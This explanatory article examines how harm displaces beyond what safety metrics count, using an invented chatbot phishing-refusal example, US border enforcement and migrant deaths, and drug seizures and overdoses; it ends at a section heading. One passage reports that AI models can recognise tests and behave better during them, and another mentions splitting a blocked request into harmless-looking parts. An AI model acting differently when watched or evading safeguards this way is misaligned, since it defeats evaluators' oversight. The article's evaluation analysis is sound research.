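# Evaluating AI safety measures when harm moves beyond what is measured

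## What does it mean for a harm to move beyond a metric?

Organisations that try to prevent harm usually judge their work by something they can count, such as arrests, inspections or blocked payments. The count can improve while the harm continues somewhere it does not cover. In an invented example, a company trains its chatbot to refuse requests for phishing messages, the fraudulent e-mails that trick people into handing over passwords. Its refusal rate for these requests rises from 20 percent in January to 70 percent in June. Most of the people it newly turns away paste the same request into another company's chatbot and send the e-mail it writes, so only slightly fewer people lose their passwords.

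Displacement is harm that an intervention causes to occur elsewhere, later, by another method or to other people. Criminologists use the term for crime that relocates after a prevention effort, but it applies to other harms too. When people replace a blocked product or service with another, as in the phishing case, the narrower term is substitution. Police forces, hospitals and border agencies faced displacement long before AI companies did. At borders, for example, the number of apprehensions can diverge from the number of migrants who die.

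### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Evaluators of public programmes distinguish a programme's inputs (money, staff, time) from its outputs, which are the things it produces, and its outcomes, which are the changes it exists to bring about. INTRAC's guide for charities, *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), uses the example of a well. Digging is an activity and the finished well is an output. An outcome might be fewer children ill from dirty water. A village can have the well without that outcome if the pump breaks or the water is bad. Definitions vary, and INTRAC notes that some also count early changes as outputs, such as what people know after a training course.

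In the phishing case, the inputs are engineers' hours and computing power, the outputs are refusals, and the outcome is the number of people who lose their passwords. A refusal rate is an output metric because it measures what the protecting body does.

The chatbot's training is one example of a safeguard, which is any measure intended to reduce harm from an AI system. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers safeguards that developers build in while training a model and others, such as tools that detect harmful outputs, that they add when they turn the model into a product. Safety training is the first kind. After a model learns from a large body of text, developers train it further on chosen examples and feedback so that it declines dangerous requests. Account bans and limits on access restrict the user without changing the model.

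Developers often check a safeguard by running a benchmark, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. A benchmark's measured distribution is the range of places, people, tasks or situations from which its cases come. For example, a set of 500 single-message requests in English has a narrow measured distribution. It leaves out requests in Swahili, conversations that build gradually towards a harmful request, and the work of AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight.

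The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed, reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real tasks people can rely on them to do.

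### Harm that moved, harm left untouched, harm concealed

When a number on a dashboard improves, the harm may have fallen, or it may have moved, as in the phishing case. Two other situations look the same on the dashboard but call for different remedies.

Suppose the chatbot wrote phishing messages in Swahili both before and after the training, and nobody had ever tested for this. The English refusal rate rises, but the harm in Swahili is unchanged, so no harm has moved. The company has a gap in coverage, which it can close by extending its own safeguard. That remedy would do little about harm that had moved to a competitor's service.

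Harm can also stay where it was but drop out of the count, because someone hides it or records it under another label. US hospitals provide a well-studied but disputed example. A federal programme begun in 2012 aims to reduce how many older patients are readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and readmissions fell. *Revisits Have Increased Since Implementation of Program Intended to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, counted returns of every kind and found that the total had risen. According to a summary in the trade journal OR Manager, emergency visits and observation stays, in which a patient occupies a hospital bed without being formally admitted, grew by more than readmissions shrank, with no change in mortality. NEJM Journal Watch reports a separate finding that a rise in observation stays offset 75 percent of the national decrease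 in avoidable hospitalisations. Other researchers studying the same programme found that total use of acute care was flat overall and fell for some conditions.

The national totals do not show how much of this was relabelling. A patient in an observation bed may get much the same care as an admitted patient, in which case little has changed except how the stay is recorded. A patient treated in the emergency department and sent home has had different care, though it may have been quite adequate. Someone has to read patients' notes to tell the two cases apart.

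Harm can be concealed in AI evaluation too. A company can lower its count of policy violations by narrowing its definition of a violation. A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen without any employee intending to deceive. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, evaluation awareness has already confounded some evaluations.

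Two further measurements make it much easier to distinguish the situations. The first tracks harm outside the measured distribution over time, starting before the intervention. The second recounts harm inside the distribution, using a record that the organisation does not control.

| What happened | The organisation's own count of harm | Harm outside the measured distribution | Independent recount inside it |
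|---|---|---|---|
| Harm moved | Falls | Rises after the intervention | Falls |
| Harm was untouched | Falls | Stays at its old level | Falls |
| Harm was concealed | Falls | Stays at its old level | Stays at its old level |

Real cases combine features from more than one row of the table. A rise in harm outside what is measured is also weak evidence on its own, since phishing, for example, might be growing everywhere for unrelated reasons. An evaluator needs a comparison group that the intervention could not have affected, and criminologists use a ratio called the weighted displacement quotient to make this comparison. It also helps to follow the people who were refused and find out what they did next.

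Most AI safety testing does not supply that last kind of evidence. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that current tests score what a model produces and neglect what a person can do with it. Red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, tends to stop once the output appears. Reports on it rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could manage with a web search. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio:

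$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the AI system}}{\text{performance of people with ordinary tools alone}}$$

A value of 1 means that the system adds nothing to what people could already do. For displacement, though, the baseline is too low because it excludes all AI assistance. Someone refused by one chatbot can still use the others. A measure of displacement should compare people who have every service with people who have all but one, and in the phishing case the resulting ratio would be close to 1.

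### Six kinds of displacement

Criminologists have a standard list of the ways crime can shift, which Hamilton-Smith traces to Reppetto (1976) and later writers, including Barr and Pease (1990). The AI examples in the table are invented to show what an evaluator might look for, and are not evidence that these shifts happen.

| What changes | Example from crime | Possible AI counterpart (invented) |
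|---|---|---|
| Place | A street drug market leaves a residential area for a remote one | A refused user goes to another company's chatbot |
| Time | Burglars wait until extra patrols end | A propaganda group waits until a company relaxes its election-season monitoring |
| Target | Car thieves pass over new cars with steering locks and take older ones | Fraudsters stop impersonating a bank whose name triggers a filter and impersonate a smaller one |
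| Method | Robbers take sledgehammers to the new screens in post offices | A user splits a blocked request into parts that each look harmless |
| Type of offence | Vehicle thieves turn to carjacking | A user who cannot get malicious software asks for romance-scam scripts |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over from an arrested one | A new seller of scam messages picks up a banned seller's customers |

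Whether the last row counts as displacement is contentious. *Defining Displacement*, part of a US series of guides for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, calls it replacement and reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make so that they can carry on. That restriction is sensible in a study of how offenders decide, but it makes no difference to a count of victims, since a company that bans one seller and gains another still has the same number of defrauded people.

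A harm can move in several ways at once. A thief who turns to a different target may also need a new method and a new neighbourhood. Attempts to adapt can also fail. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, post-office robbers who turned to sledgehammers mostly failed because the screens withstood the new tactic too.

### The net effect

The basic sum has two terms:

$$\text{net effect} = \text{change where one measures} + \text{change everywhere else}$$

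In the phishing case, suppose 100 people ask the chatbot for a message each month. In January, 80 of them get one, and in June, 30 do, so the change where the company measures is −50. Of the 50 people newly refused, 40 get their message from another service and 10 give up. The 20 people who were already refused in January do the same in June as they did then. The change everywhere else is therefore +40, and the net effect is −10. The safeguard reduces the number of people who get a message by 10, which is a fifth of the reduction implied by the refusal rate.

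The second term can also be negative, meaning that harm falls in places the intervention did not target. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. It can happen because offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches, or because the alternatives take more effort than they are worth. If news of the refusals deterred five people who would otherwise have used a rival chatbot, and none of the 50 went elsewhere, the net effect would be −55, and the company would underestimate its success if it looked only at its own figures.

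Britain required steering-column locks in new cars from 1970, and new cars fell from 20.9 percent of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973. But thieves took older cars instead, so the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant. This displacement wiped out most of the gain, at least at first. In Germany, a motorcycle helmet law made thieves without helmets easy to spot after 1980, and by 1986 motorcycle thefts had dropped from about 150,000 a year to about 50,000. Car thefts rose over the same period from about 64,000 to 70,000, but even if the law caused the whole increase, car and motorcycle thefts combined fell by about 94,000 a year. Bicycle thefts rose for a while and then fell below their 1980 level. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which describes both cases, treats the British one as a rarity.

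A review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, supports this. Across evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in particular situations, researchers who looked for displacement saw it 26 percent of the time and diffusion 27 percent of the time. Crime shifted to a different time in 36 percent of the tests for that kind of displacement, the highest rate, and to a different method in 22 percent, the lowest. The figure for time is based on little evidence, since only about one study in twenty looked for that kind.

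It would be rash to apply these averages to AI. Crime stays put largely because moving takes effort. A burglar, for example, has to learn a new neighbourhood. Switching to a rival chatbot takes almost no effort, though the rival may refuse as well. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, most closed models from reputable developers decline requests for sexual abuse material or for fake nude images of real people. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, cannot be effectively safeguarded in that way. They offer an alternative, but setting one up can take some skill, and the people who have that skill are probably not typical. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which studies cybercrime communities, similarly concludes that guardrails do limit how far some harms scale up, but that specialists with time and motivation work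 around them or retrain models.

A sum of counts also treats every incident as equal. If forty phishing messages that used to go to strangers now go to hospital administrators, the count is still forty, even if the new messages do more harm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guide calls displacement "benign" when the new harm is smaller or less serious than the old, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and "malign" when matters get worse. The guide warns that "you cannot find displacement unless you look for it," but no evaluator can look everywhere, so the practical course is to decide before the intervention where the harm would most easily go and to start measuring there.

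### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Readers may mistake displacement for an instance of Goodhart's law or Campbell's law, two well-known rules about how measures fail. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of his law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view of social programmes. His law holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor.

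Campbell's examples show people corrupting both a measure and the process it is meant to monitor. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, some departments didn't record complaints until they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to the test. AI developers face a similar problem when benchmark questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

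Campbell's law is about people who have a reason to make a number look good, but displacement can happen without them. In the phishing case, every refusal is real, the company counts honestly, and its engineers want less fraud. The fraudsters neither know nor care what the refusal rate is. They want an e-mail and can get one elsewhere. Goodhart's original wording covers this, since it requires only that behaviour changes under control, but the popular version leads people to look for somebody who gamed the target. British car makers fitted working locks, and the theft figures were accurate. An auditor who checked both for cheating would have found nothing wrong, even though thieves were still stealing older cars.

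## What happened when US border enforcement was judged by apprehensions?

The US Border Patrol guards the border between official crossing points. Its best-known figure is the number of people it arrests there, which it calls apprehensions. This output metric is hard to interpret on its own because apprehensions fall when fewer people try to cross, but also when people move to a stretch with fewer agents or get better at hiding. In the 1990s, officials read falling apprehensions around two cities as success, but much of the traffic had moved to the Arizona desert, where deaths rose for years afterwards.

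### Prevention through deterrence

At the start of the 1990s, the busiest illegal routes ran through urban areas, especially El Paso in Texas and San Diego in California. In 1993 the Border Patrol launched Operation Hold the Line, which concentrated agents and equipment around El Paso. Apprehensions there dropped sharply. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border*, a study of fencing and migrant deaths in Arizona, reports that the agency called the operation a success and set out to repeat it. Operation Gatekeeper followed in San Diego in 1994, and the Border Patrol reported that illegal crossings there fell by 75 percent over the next few years.

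The Attorney General announced a national version of the plan in 1994. The strategy, "prevention through deterrence", was to make illegal entry so difficult and expensive that fewer people would try it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later described the assumptions behind it in *Illegal Immigration* (2006). New agents and technology would go first to the sectors with the most illegal activity, which planners identified by apprehensions. Planners expected that once the Border Patrol controlled the cities, traffic would shift to remote areas, where agents could detect people more easily, and that rivers, mountains and the desert would discourage others from crossing.

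The planners expected displacement and thought it would help them, but the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which ran the Border Patrol at the time, did not anticipate how many people would try to cross the desert. Its analysis of apprehensions later indicated that enforcement in San Diego and El Paso had redirected migrants to eastern California and Arizona. A third operation, Safeguard, had begun around Tucson, Arizona, in 1994, but it had too few resources for the new arrivals, and the agency had to reinforce it in 1999.

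Displacement of this kind is not necessarily harmful. If agents had caught most people within hours and the others had turned back, crossing in the desert might have been no deadlier than crossing in the city. Checking this requires death counts from before and after 1994, but the Border Patrol did not record deaths systematically until 1998.

### What the death certificates showed

GAO avoided this problem by using records that the Border Patrol had not collected. Coroners and medical examiners, the local officials who investigate deaths, file a certificate for every death in the United States, and the National Center for Health Statistics compiles them. GAO analysed these certificates for 1990 to 2003. It compared them with the Border Patrol's records for 1998 to 2005 and with University of Houston studies of state death registries for 1985 to 1998.

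Death certificates do not record whether someone was crossing the border, so the auditors identified likely migrants by place of birth, residence and cause of death in 45 counties on or near the border. This method can miss migrants and include people who were not migrating. It is better for tracking a trend than for estimating a total, if its errors stay about the same from year to year.

All three sources gave a similar U-shaped curve. Deaths declined in the early 1990s, began to climb in the middle of the decade, and by 2005 had more than doubled from their 1995 level. Estimates of illegal entries did not show a matching rise. Between 1998 and 2004, estimated entries fell by 16 percent and apprehensions by 25 percent, while the deaths in the Border Patrol's records rose from 254 to 328. The change in deaths per apprehension was therefore

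$$\frac{328/254}{1-0.25} \approx 1.72$$

which is an increase of about 72 percent. With estimated entries in place of apprehensions, the increase is about 54 percent. Crossing had become more dangerous on either measure, unless the Border Patrol had simply become better at recording deaths.

Most of the increase was in the Border Patrol's Tucson sector, one of nine on the south-west border, which includes much of the Arizona desert. Recorded deaths there rose from 11 in 1998 to 216 in 2005, or from about 4 percent of the border's total to 46 percent. The total for the other eight sectors hardly changed.

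The figure of 216 may partly reflect a change in the Tucson sector's record-keeping. Medical officials in one county with many deaths told GAO that the sector began asking them for information only in 2005. GAO's comparison for Pima County, which includes the city of Tucson, is consistent with that.

| Year | Deaths counted by the county medical examiner | Deaths counted by the Border Patrol |
|---|---|---|
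| 2002 | 139 | 95 |
| 2003 | 131 | 75 |
| 2004 | 130 | 84 |
| 2005 | 155 | 154 |

Between 2004 and 2005 the Border Patrol's count rose by 70 and the medical examiner's by 25, so about 45 of the additional deaths were probably of a kind that the Border Patrol had been missing. Better recording cannot explain the whole trend, however, because death certificates also show it. According to the certificates, annual deaths along the entire border rose by 195 between 1990 and 2003, with 153 of the increase in the Tucson sector. A 2006 study by Rubio-Goldsmith and colleagues, reviewed in *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border*, found that the Pima County medical examiner's office handled an average of 14 migrant deaths a year in the 1990s and 160 a year from 2000 to 2005.

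The causes of death changed along with the location. In the early 1990s, traffic accidents accounted for more than half of the deaths that GAO identified from death certificates, since people were running across busy roads near the cities. By 2003 the share was below 30 percent. Heat accounted for about 4 percent of deaths in 1990 and more than 30 percent by 2001, and it was the leading cause from the late 1990s. This is good evidence for displacement, because a general rise in migration or more diligent counting would have added deaths of every kind, rather than replacing road accidents near San Diego with heatstroke in Arizona.

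San Diego's share of all deaths fell over the same period from more than a third to 8 percent. Not all of that drop was due to the strategy, because deaths there were already declining before 1994. Total deaths along the whole border still rose, so the displacement was what criminologists call malign.

GAO was more cautious about why the Tucson sector became so deadly. After 2000, apprehensions there generally fell while deaths kept rising. The terrain, the summer heat and smugglers who abandoned slow walkers may all have made the journey riskier. Alternatively, agents may have been catching a smaller share of the people who crossed, so that crossings fell less than apprehensions did. Either possibility is a reason not to treat the fall in apprehensions as a fall in harm.

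Later research on fencing also suggests that enforcement changed where people crossed, though some of it is weak. After the Secure Fence Act of 2006, the government built about 613 miles of fences and vehicle barriers by April 2009. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* maps Arizona deaths before and after, and tests where they cluster more than expected by chance. The clusters were larger after the fencing, and the study concludes that people had taken more dangerous routes, but a map of clusters cannot establish that without a control area. Two economic studies that it reviews provide more direct evidence. Feigenberg (2020) found that new fencing reduced crossings by 27 percent in the area where it was built. Allen, Dobbin and Morten (2019) found that barriers changed people's routes but had little or no effect on the total number who crossed.

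### Deaths that the Border Patrol did not record

By 2005 the Border Patrol's count for Pima County had almost caught up with the medical examiner's. Researchers at the University of Arizona later compared three decades of both sets of records for southern Arizona, and found that the two matched closely through the early and mid-2000s. In 2014 they began to diverge. For fiscal years 2014 to 2020 the medical examiner counted the remains of 855 suspected migrants and the Tucson sector counted 488, according to The Intercept's *The Border Patrol Is Systemically Failing to Count Migrant Deaths*. In fiscal 2020 alone the figures were 206 and 42. (A US fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2020 ended in September 2020.)

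Border Patrol probably missed more deaths than the difference between the two totals. Its Tucson sector covers nearly all of Arizona, whereas the medical examiner is responsible for five southern counties, so a complete Border Patrol count should have been the higher of the two. Neither list includes people whose bodies nobody has found, although statisticians can sometimes estimate how many deaths two lists have both missed.

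When the gap opened, the agency was reporting fewer deaths. In September 2014 it announced 284 deaths along the border for the fiscal year to date, down from 420 in the same period a year earlier. Officials credited extra staff and better surveillance, which they said had helped agents reach more stranded migrants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Border agency reports fewer immigrant deaths* (2014). Some of the fall may have come from deaths that the Tucson sector had stopped recording, but the published totals do not show how much.

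GAO's *Southwest Border* (2022) reports that the Border Patrol was not recording all the deaths in which somebody else had found the body first. The agency's manual told agents to record the death of any suspected migrant inside the target zone, the same 45 counties, whether or not the agency was involved. Tucson officials consulted the medical examiner's data for "overall situational awareness" but did not add those deaths to their own system. The Intercept reported that the officials blamed confusion over definitions and turnover among supervisors. Daniel Martínez, one of the University of Arizona researchers, replied that this did not fully explain why the undercount had begun so suddenly, since the medical examiner's office routinely gave the sector its figures.

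No one has shown that the agency set out to hide deaths, but the effect on readers of its statistics was much the same as if it had. In its report to Congress for fiscal 2020, the Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, described known deaths as relatively stable from 2017 to 2019 and said that rescues had increased, but did not mention that its data were incomplete. The deaths of the late 1990s had moved to a new place, whereas many of these later deaths were in a sector that the agency already covered and were no longer included in its count.

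Other deaths fall outside the count by definition, which is a gap in coverage rather than displacement. When 19 migrants suffocated in the back of a lorry near Victoria, Texas, GAO noted that the Border Patrol would not have included them because Victoria lies outside the target zone and agents had no direct part in the case. US figures also omit people who drown in the Rio Grande and wash up on the Mexican bank.

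The most detailed border-wide comparison comes from No More Deaths, an advocacy group that wants to abolish the Border Patrol. For its *US-Mexico Border Death Database* (2025), volunteers and researchers matched the agency's records person by person with those of medical examiners, coroners and sheriffs from 2002 to April 2025. They found 20 to 40 percent more deaths than the official count, depending on the sector. They also found that the agency had recorded some deaths from border wall falls as exposure or undetermined, although the medical examiner had clearly attributed them to a fall. The group's politics are a reason to check its work, particularly where it infers intent, but the method is sound in principle and the result fits what GAO and the Arizona researchers found with other data.

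### A life-saving programme with no measure of lives saved

The Border Patrol has run a Missing Migrant Program across the south-west border since 2017. It installs rescue beacons and emergency-call signs in remote areas, searches for people in distress and helps to identify the dead. In 2022 GAO recommended that the agency record deaths that others discover, disclose the limits of its data and make a plan to evaluate the programme. According to GAO's *Border Security* (2025), the agency had acted on all three recommendations by April 2025, revising its guidance, explaining the limits to Congress and setting a timetable for the evaluation.

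The evaluation was a form that each sector filled in every six months, reporting whether it had spent the programme's budget, met local medical examiners monthly and added one or two outside partners a year. A sector could meet all of these targets even if deaths in its area doubled. Border Patrol officials told GAO that the programme should not be judged by deaths, because changing migration patterns and other factors beyond their control affect the number.

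They have a point, because if twice as many people cross in a hot summer, deaths may rise however well the beacons work. GAO made the same argument in 2006, when it criticised the agency for crediting two earlier initiatives with reducing deaths between 2003 and 2004 without accounting for weather, routes or the number of people crossing. It proposed adjusting for those factors statistically, which requires data on deaths. An evaluator could also compare similar areas with and without beacons. GAO's 2025 report made two new recommendations, that the agency design an evaluation around specific questions and then collect information relevant to the programme's purpose. The agency's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), agreed to both and promised an evaluation plan.

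### Apprehensions and deaths in 2025 and 2026

Apprehensions on the south-west border later fell to 237,538 in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1970, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Sep 25 Border Brief* (2025). In fiscal 2026 they fell to 98,708. DHS's October announcement, *DHS Reports Lowest Border Crossings in U.S. History for FY 2026* (2026), compared this with an average of more than 1.8 million a year under President Biden, a decline of 95 percent. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said, "The results could not be clearer: strong enforcement works."

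Press coverage often treats arrests as a count of attempts to cross illegally, as Giaritelli (2026) did in the Washington Examiner article *Illegal immigration attempts down 95% in Trump's first year versus under Biden*. An opinion article in the same newspaper, *What Trump's record border numbers are hiding* (2026), had pointed out in July that apprehensions leave out successful entries and do not explain why fewer people set off.

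This time the announcement included deaths. Those that the Border Patrol identified fell by nearly 80 percent compared with the Biden years. If that is even roughly right, far fewer people are dying along the border as a whole, and nothing like the full harm has moved elsewhere within it. But deaths fell by less than apprehensions did, so the number of deaths per apprehension went up:

$$\frac{1-0.80}{1-0.95} = 4$$

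With the unrounded apprehension figures, the answer is closer to 3.6. WOLA is a research and advocacy group in Washington, and its *Weekly U.S.-Mexico Border Update* (2024) lists Border Patrol totals of 568 deaths in fiscal 2021, 895 in 2022, 704 in 2023 and at least 560 in 2024. The average is about 680 a year, or 38 per 100,000 apprehensions. A fall of nearly 80 percent would leave about 140 deaths in fiscal 2026, or about 140 per 100,000 apprehensions.

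The journey is not necessarily four times as dangerous. In the Biden years, many people crossed the border and gave themselves up to the first agent they saw to claim asylum, which added to apprehensions without their walking for days through the desert. The government has since suspended asylum at the border, so a larger share of those who still come are trying to avoid agents, which was always the riskier way to cross. Some of the remains found in 2026 also belong to people who crossed in earlier, busier years, which inflates the ratio whenever crossings drop.

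Arizona has the best independent data. Humane Borders, a charity that puts out water in the desert, maintains a public map of deaths with the Pima County medical examiner's office. By early August 2026 it had recorded 73 sets of remains in the state, up from 59 a year earlier (WOLA, 2026; the Tucson television station KGUN, 2026). *Fewer migrants are crossing the Mexico-Arizona border* (Queiroz Fonseca, 2026) reported 89 by 21 October, compared with 102 in all of 2025. At that pace the year would end with 110 to 120.

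That would be more than in 2025 but not unusual. *Volunteers keep desert water stations alive for migrants* (Tucson Spotlight, 2026) reports that annual totals since 2010 have ranged from about 100 to 229, with the high in 2021 and the low in 2025. It gives a slightly different 2025 total of 108. The Arizona Daily Star (2026) reported that July's 19 deaths were the most for any month in two years, but that July 2005 had 69. Arizona's deaths have fallen only to about half their 2021 peak, while apprehensions along the whole border are down by about 95 percent.

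The rise in deaths since 2025 is hard to interpret because it may simply reflect more crossings. Border Patrol made 9,295 apprehensions in July 2026, which was 84 percent below July 2024 but double the 4,592 of July 2025. WOLA suggests that many of the people now crossing are long-term US residents who were deported and are trying to return to their families. However, the doubling applies only to July, and in January apprehensions were 79 percent lower than a year before.

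Remains can lie in the desert for years, so a body may be found long after the person died. But KGUN reports that most of the remains on the Humane Borders map were found soon after death. Two people whose bodies searchers recovered in the spring of 2026 had died within about a day of discovery, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

The count also depends on where people go in the desert, because Border Patrol agents, hikers and aid workers find many of the remains, according to the ACLU of Arizona. *Border deaths persist even as fewer cross* (Migoya, 2026) reports that aid groups now warn that closing desert water stations could lead to more deaths. The closures might also leave fewer volunteers in the desert to find remains, so deaths could rise while the count fell.

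Finally, the Arizona count covers only part of the border. The sector with the most apprehensions in July 2026 was the Rio Grande Valley in south Texas. Much of the land there is private ranchland, and some of the counties are among the poorest in the country, which makes it harder to find and investigate bodies. The Arizona figures are also surprising given the federal ones. If the Border Patrol identified only about 140 deaths in fiscal 2026, Arizona's independent count would equal well over half that number. Perhaps deaths have become concentrated in Arizona, or perhaps the Border Patrol is again missing bodies that others find. DHS would have to publish its count by sector for anyone to tell which.

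### The Border Patrol's own explanation

The Border Patrol has generally attributed deaths to smugglers, and falls in deaths to its rescues and to a decline in crossings.

Smuggling does not explain why deaths rose so much more in the Tucson sector than in the others. GAO found evidence in 2006 that migrants were hiring smugglers more often in all nine sectors, but most of the additional deaths were in Tucson. Smugglers do kill people, and agency press releases that GAO cites describe overloaded rafts, unventilated trailers and migrants left behind because they could not keep up. But enforcement also creates business for smugglers, since a person who could once walk into San Diego unaided needs a guide to cross the Sonoran Desert. Planners had wanted crossing to become more expensive, and smugglers' fees were part of that expense.

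Rescues save some lives, and DHS argued in 2006 that arresting people before they got into trouble also saved lives. But the number of rescues is a poor guide to whether the border is getting safer, because rescues and deaths both tend to rise when more people are in danger. The Border Patrol rescued more than 4,900 people in fiscal 2019 and found about 300 dead. In fiscal 2023 it rescued 42,340 and recorded 704 deaths. What counts as a rescue also varies. Officials told GAO that on the south-west border, people in a large group who need no medical attention do not count, while in the Miami sector everyone stranded on an uninhabited island does.

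The decline in crossings is the most convincing of the three explanations for the recent fall in deaths, though it does not explain the earlier period, when estimated entries fell but deaths rose. Testing it requires a good estimate of how many people cross without being caught, and DHS does not have one. Its statistical model of unlawful entries relies on a 2016 model of deterrence, and the department's own statisticians consider the results increasingly problematic, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (June 2026). The model also depends on a Mexican survey that asks migrants caught by agents whether they will try again, and the survey did not run in 2021 or 2022. Customs and Border Protection is developing an alternative, but the statisticians thought its estimate of how many people evade arrest was too high.

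GAO has made eight recommendations about these border statistics since 2019, and DHS has agreed to all of them. By May 2026 it had carried out two, which concerned how it reports uncertainty in its models. Six remained open:

- check systematically whether the data behind each measure are reliable;
- tell readers about the limitations that this check reveals;
- work with the department's agencies to report the measures as the law defines them;
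- consult Congress about making the measures more useful;
- test whether the deterrence model still predicts well;
- use the results to update or replace the model.

The Office of Homeland Security Statistics is responsible for most of this work. Its officials told GAO in February 2026 that they lacked the resources to check the data systematically, though they later agreed that they could start by asking the agencies that supply the data about its reliability. The office's longtime head, Marc Rosenblum, who had served under both Democratic and Republican administrations, resigned in late July. WOLA, citing Nick Miroff's reporting in *The Atlantic*, notes that governments of both parties have delayed or spun unfavourable border figures, but that Miroff considers the current distortions extreme.

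## Do drug seizures and tamper-resistant pills reduce overdose deaths?

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reports that its officers at ports of entry seized more than 40,000 pounds of fentanyl in fiscal 2023 and 2024, which it equates to over 2 billion doses. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 50 times as potent as heroin and the leading cause of US overdose deaths. A seized dose cannot kill anyone, but the person who would have taken it may take something else.

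### What a seizure figure measures

US Customs and Border Protection's fentanyl seizures grew from about 1.25 metric tons in 2019 to 12.3 in 2023. *Criminal Justice Interventions During the Overdose Crisis* (Neil and Kilmer) cites drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter's warning that seizure figures depend on at least three things: how much of a drug traffickers move, how carefully they hide it and how hard police look for it. The tenfold rise could therefore mean better policing, more fentanyl or both.

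If seizures had made fentanyl scarce, its price should have risen, but one study that Neil and Kilmer cite found that the purity-adjusted wholesale price of fentanyl powder fell significantly between 2016 and 2021. According to provisional figures, about 108,000 people died of overdoses in 2023, and about 75,000 of those deaths involved synthetic opioids.

Weight is also a poor measure of how much of the drug officers have removed. CBP's totals appear to add powder and pills together without adjusting for purity, and pills are mostly filler. In separate seizure data from police nationwide, pills rose from 10 percent of fentanyl seizures in 2017 to 49 percent in 2023. Neil and Kilmer estimate that the 115 million pills seized in 2023 held only about 0.23 metric tons of pure fentanyl.

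### Overdoses near police seizures

Drug seizures might even increase overdose deaths. Ray, Korzeniewski and colleagues (2023) describe how this could happen in *Spatiotemporal Analysis Exploring the Effect of Law Enforcement Drug Market Disruptions*. Someone who depends on opioids has a regular seller and knows roughly how strong the product is. When police arrest the seller or take the drugs, the person goes into withdrawal. Even a short break also lowers their tolerance, which is the amount the body can take before breathing fails. To escape withdrawal, they buy in a hurry from a new seller, whose product may be much stronger, so an amount that was survivable last week may now be fatal. People who use cocaine or methamphetamine run a related risk, because a new seller's stimulants may contain fentanyl and they may have no tolerance for opioids.

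Ray and colleagues looked for this pattern in Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, in 2020 and 2021. Their data on seizures came from the police property room, on deaths from the coroner, and on non-fatal overdoses from ambulance records. They left out seizures that would not have disrupted a local market, such as those of drugs that officers found or bought undercover. They compared the remaining 2,110 opioid seizures and 3,039 stimulant seizures with 1,171 fatal and 12,590 non-fatal overdoses.

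The researchers counted overdoses within 100, 250 and 500 metres of each seizure, over periods of 7, 14 and 21 days. To estimate how many would fall within those limits by chance, they shuffled the seizure dates 200 times, kept the locations and overdoses unchanged, and counted again. Within 500 metres and seven days of opioid seizures, there were twice as many fatal overdoses as expected by chance. Over 21 days the excess was much smaller, with 23.6 fatal overdoses per 100 seizures compared with the 18.0 to 22.7 expected by chance. The pattern was weaker for stimulant seizures and was statistically significant only within 100 metres and seven days.

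The property room logs every confiscated item separately, and the study counts each item as a seizure. If officers take five bags from one flat and a neighbour dies that week, the study counts the death five times. The rates therefore can't be used to calculate how many deaths seizures caused. If the shuffling also moved the five bags to five different dates, it would have understated how much the count varies by chance. With a correctly calculated range, a result as close to it as 23.6 might fall inside.

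The second test comes from San Francisco, a much denser city. *Law Enforcement Drug Seizures and Opioid-Involved Overdose Mortality* (Kral, Humphrey and colleagues, 2025) compared roughly 2,700 seizures that involved a drug-dealing charge with 1,833 opioid deaths between January 2020 and August 2023. Its model divides the risk of a fatal overdose into two parts. The background part depends on population density, neighbourhood deprivation, the long-term trend and the Covid lockdown. In the other part, each death can raise the chance of another one nearby soon afterwards, and the researchers tested whether a recent seizure made that more likely. The table gives the risk after a seizure as a multiple of the risk without one.

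| Distance from the seizure | Within 1 day | Within 2 days | Within 3 days | Within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| 250 metres | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| 500 metres | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.12 |

All twelve results are statistically significant, and the risk declines with distance and time, as Kral and colleagues had predicted. The largest figure is also the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.06 to 2.83.

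### Did the seizures cause the deaths?

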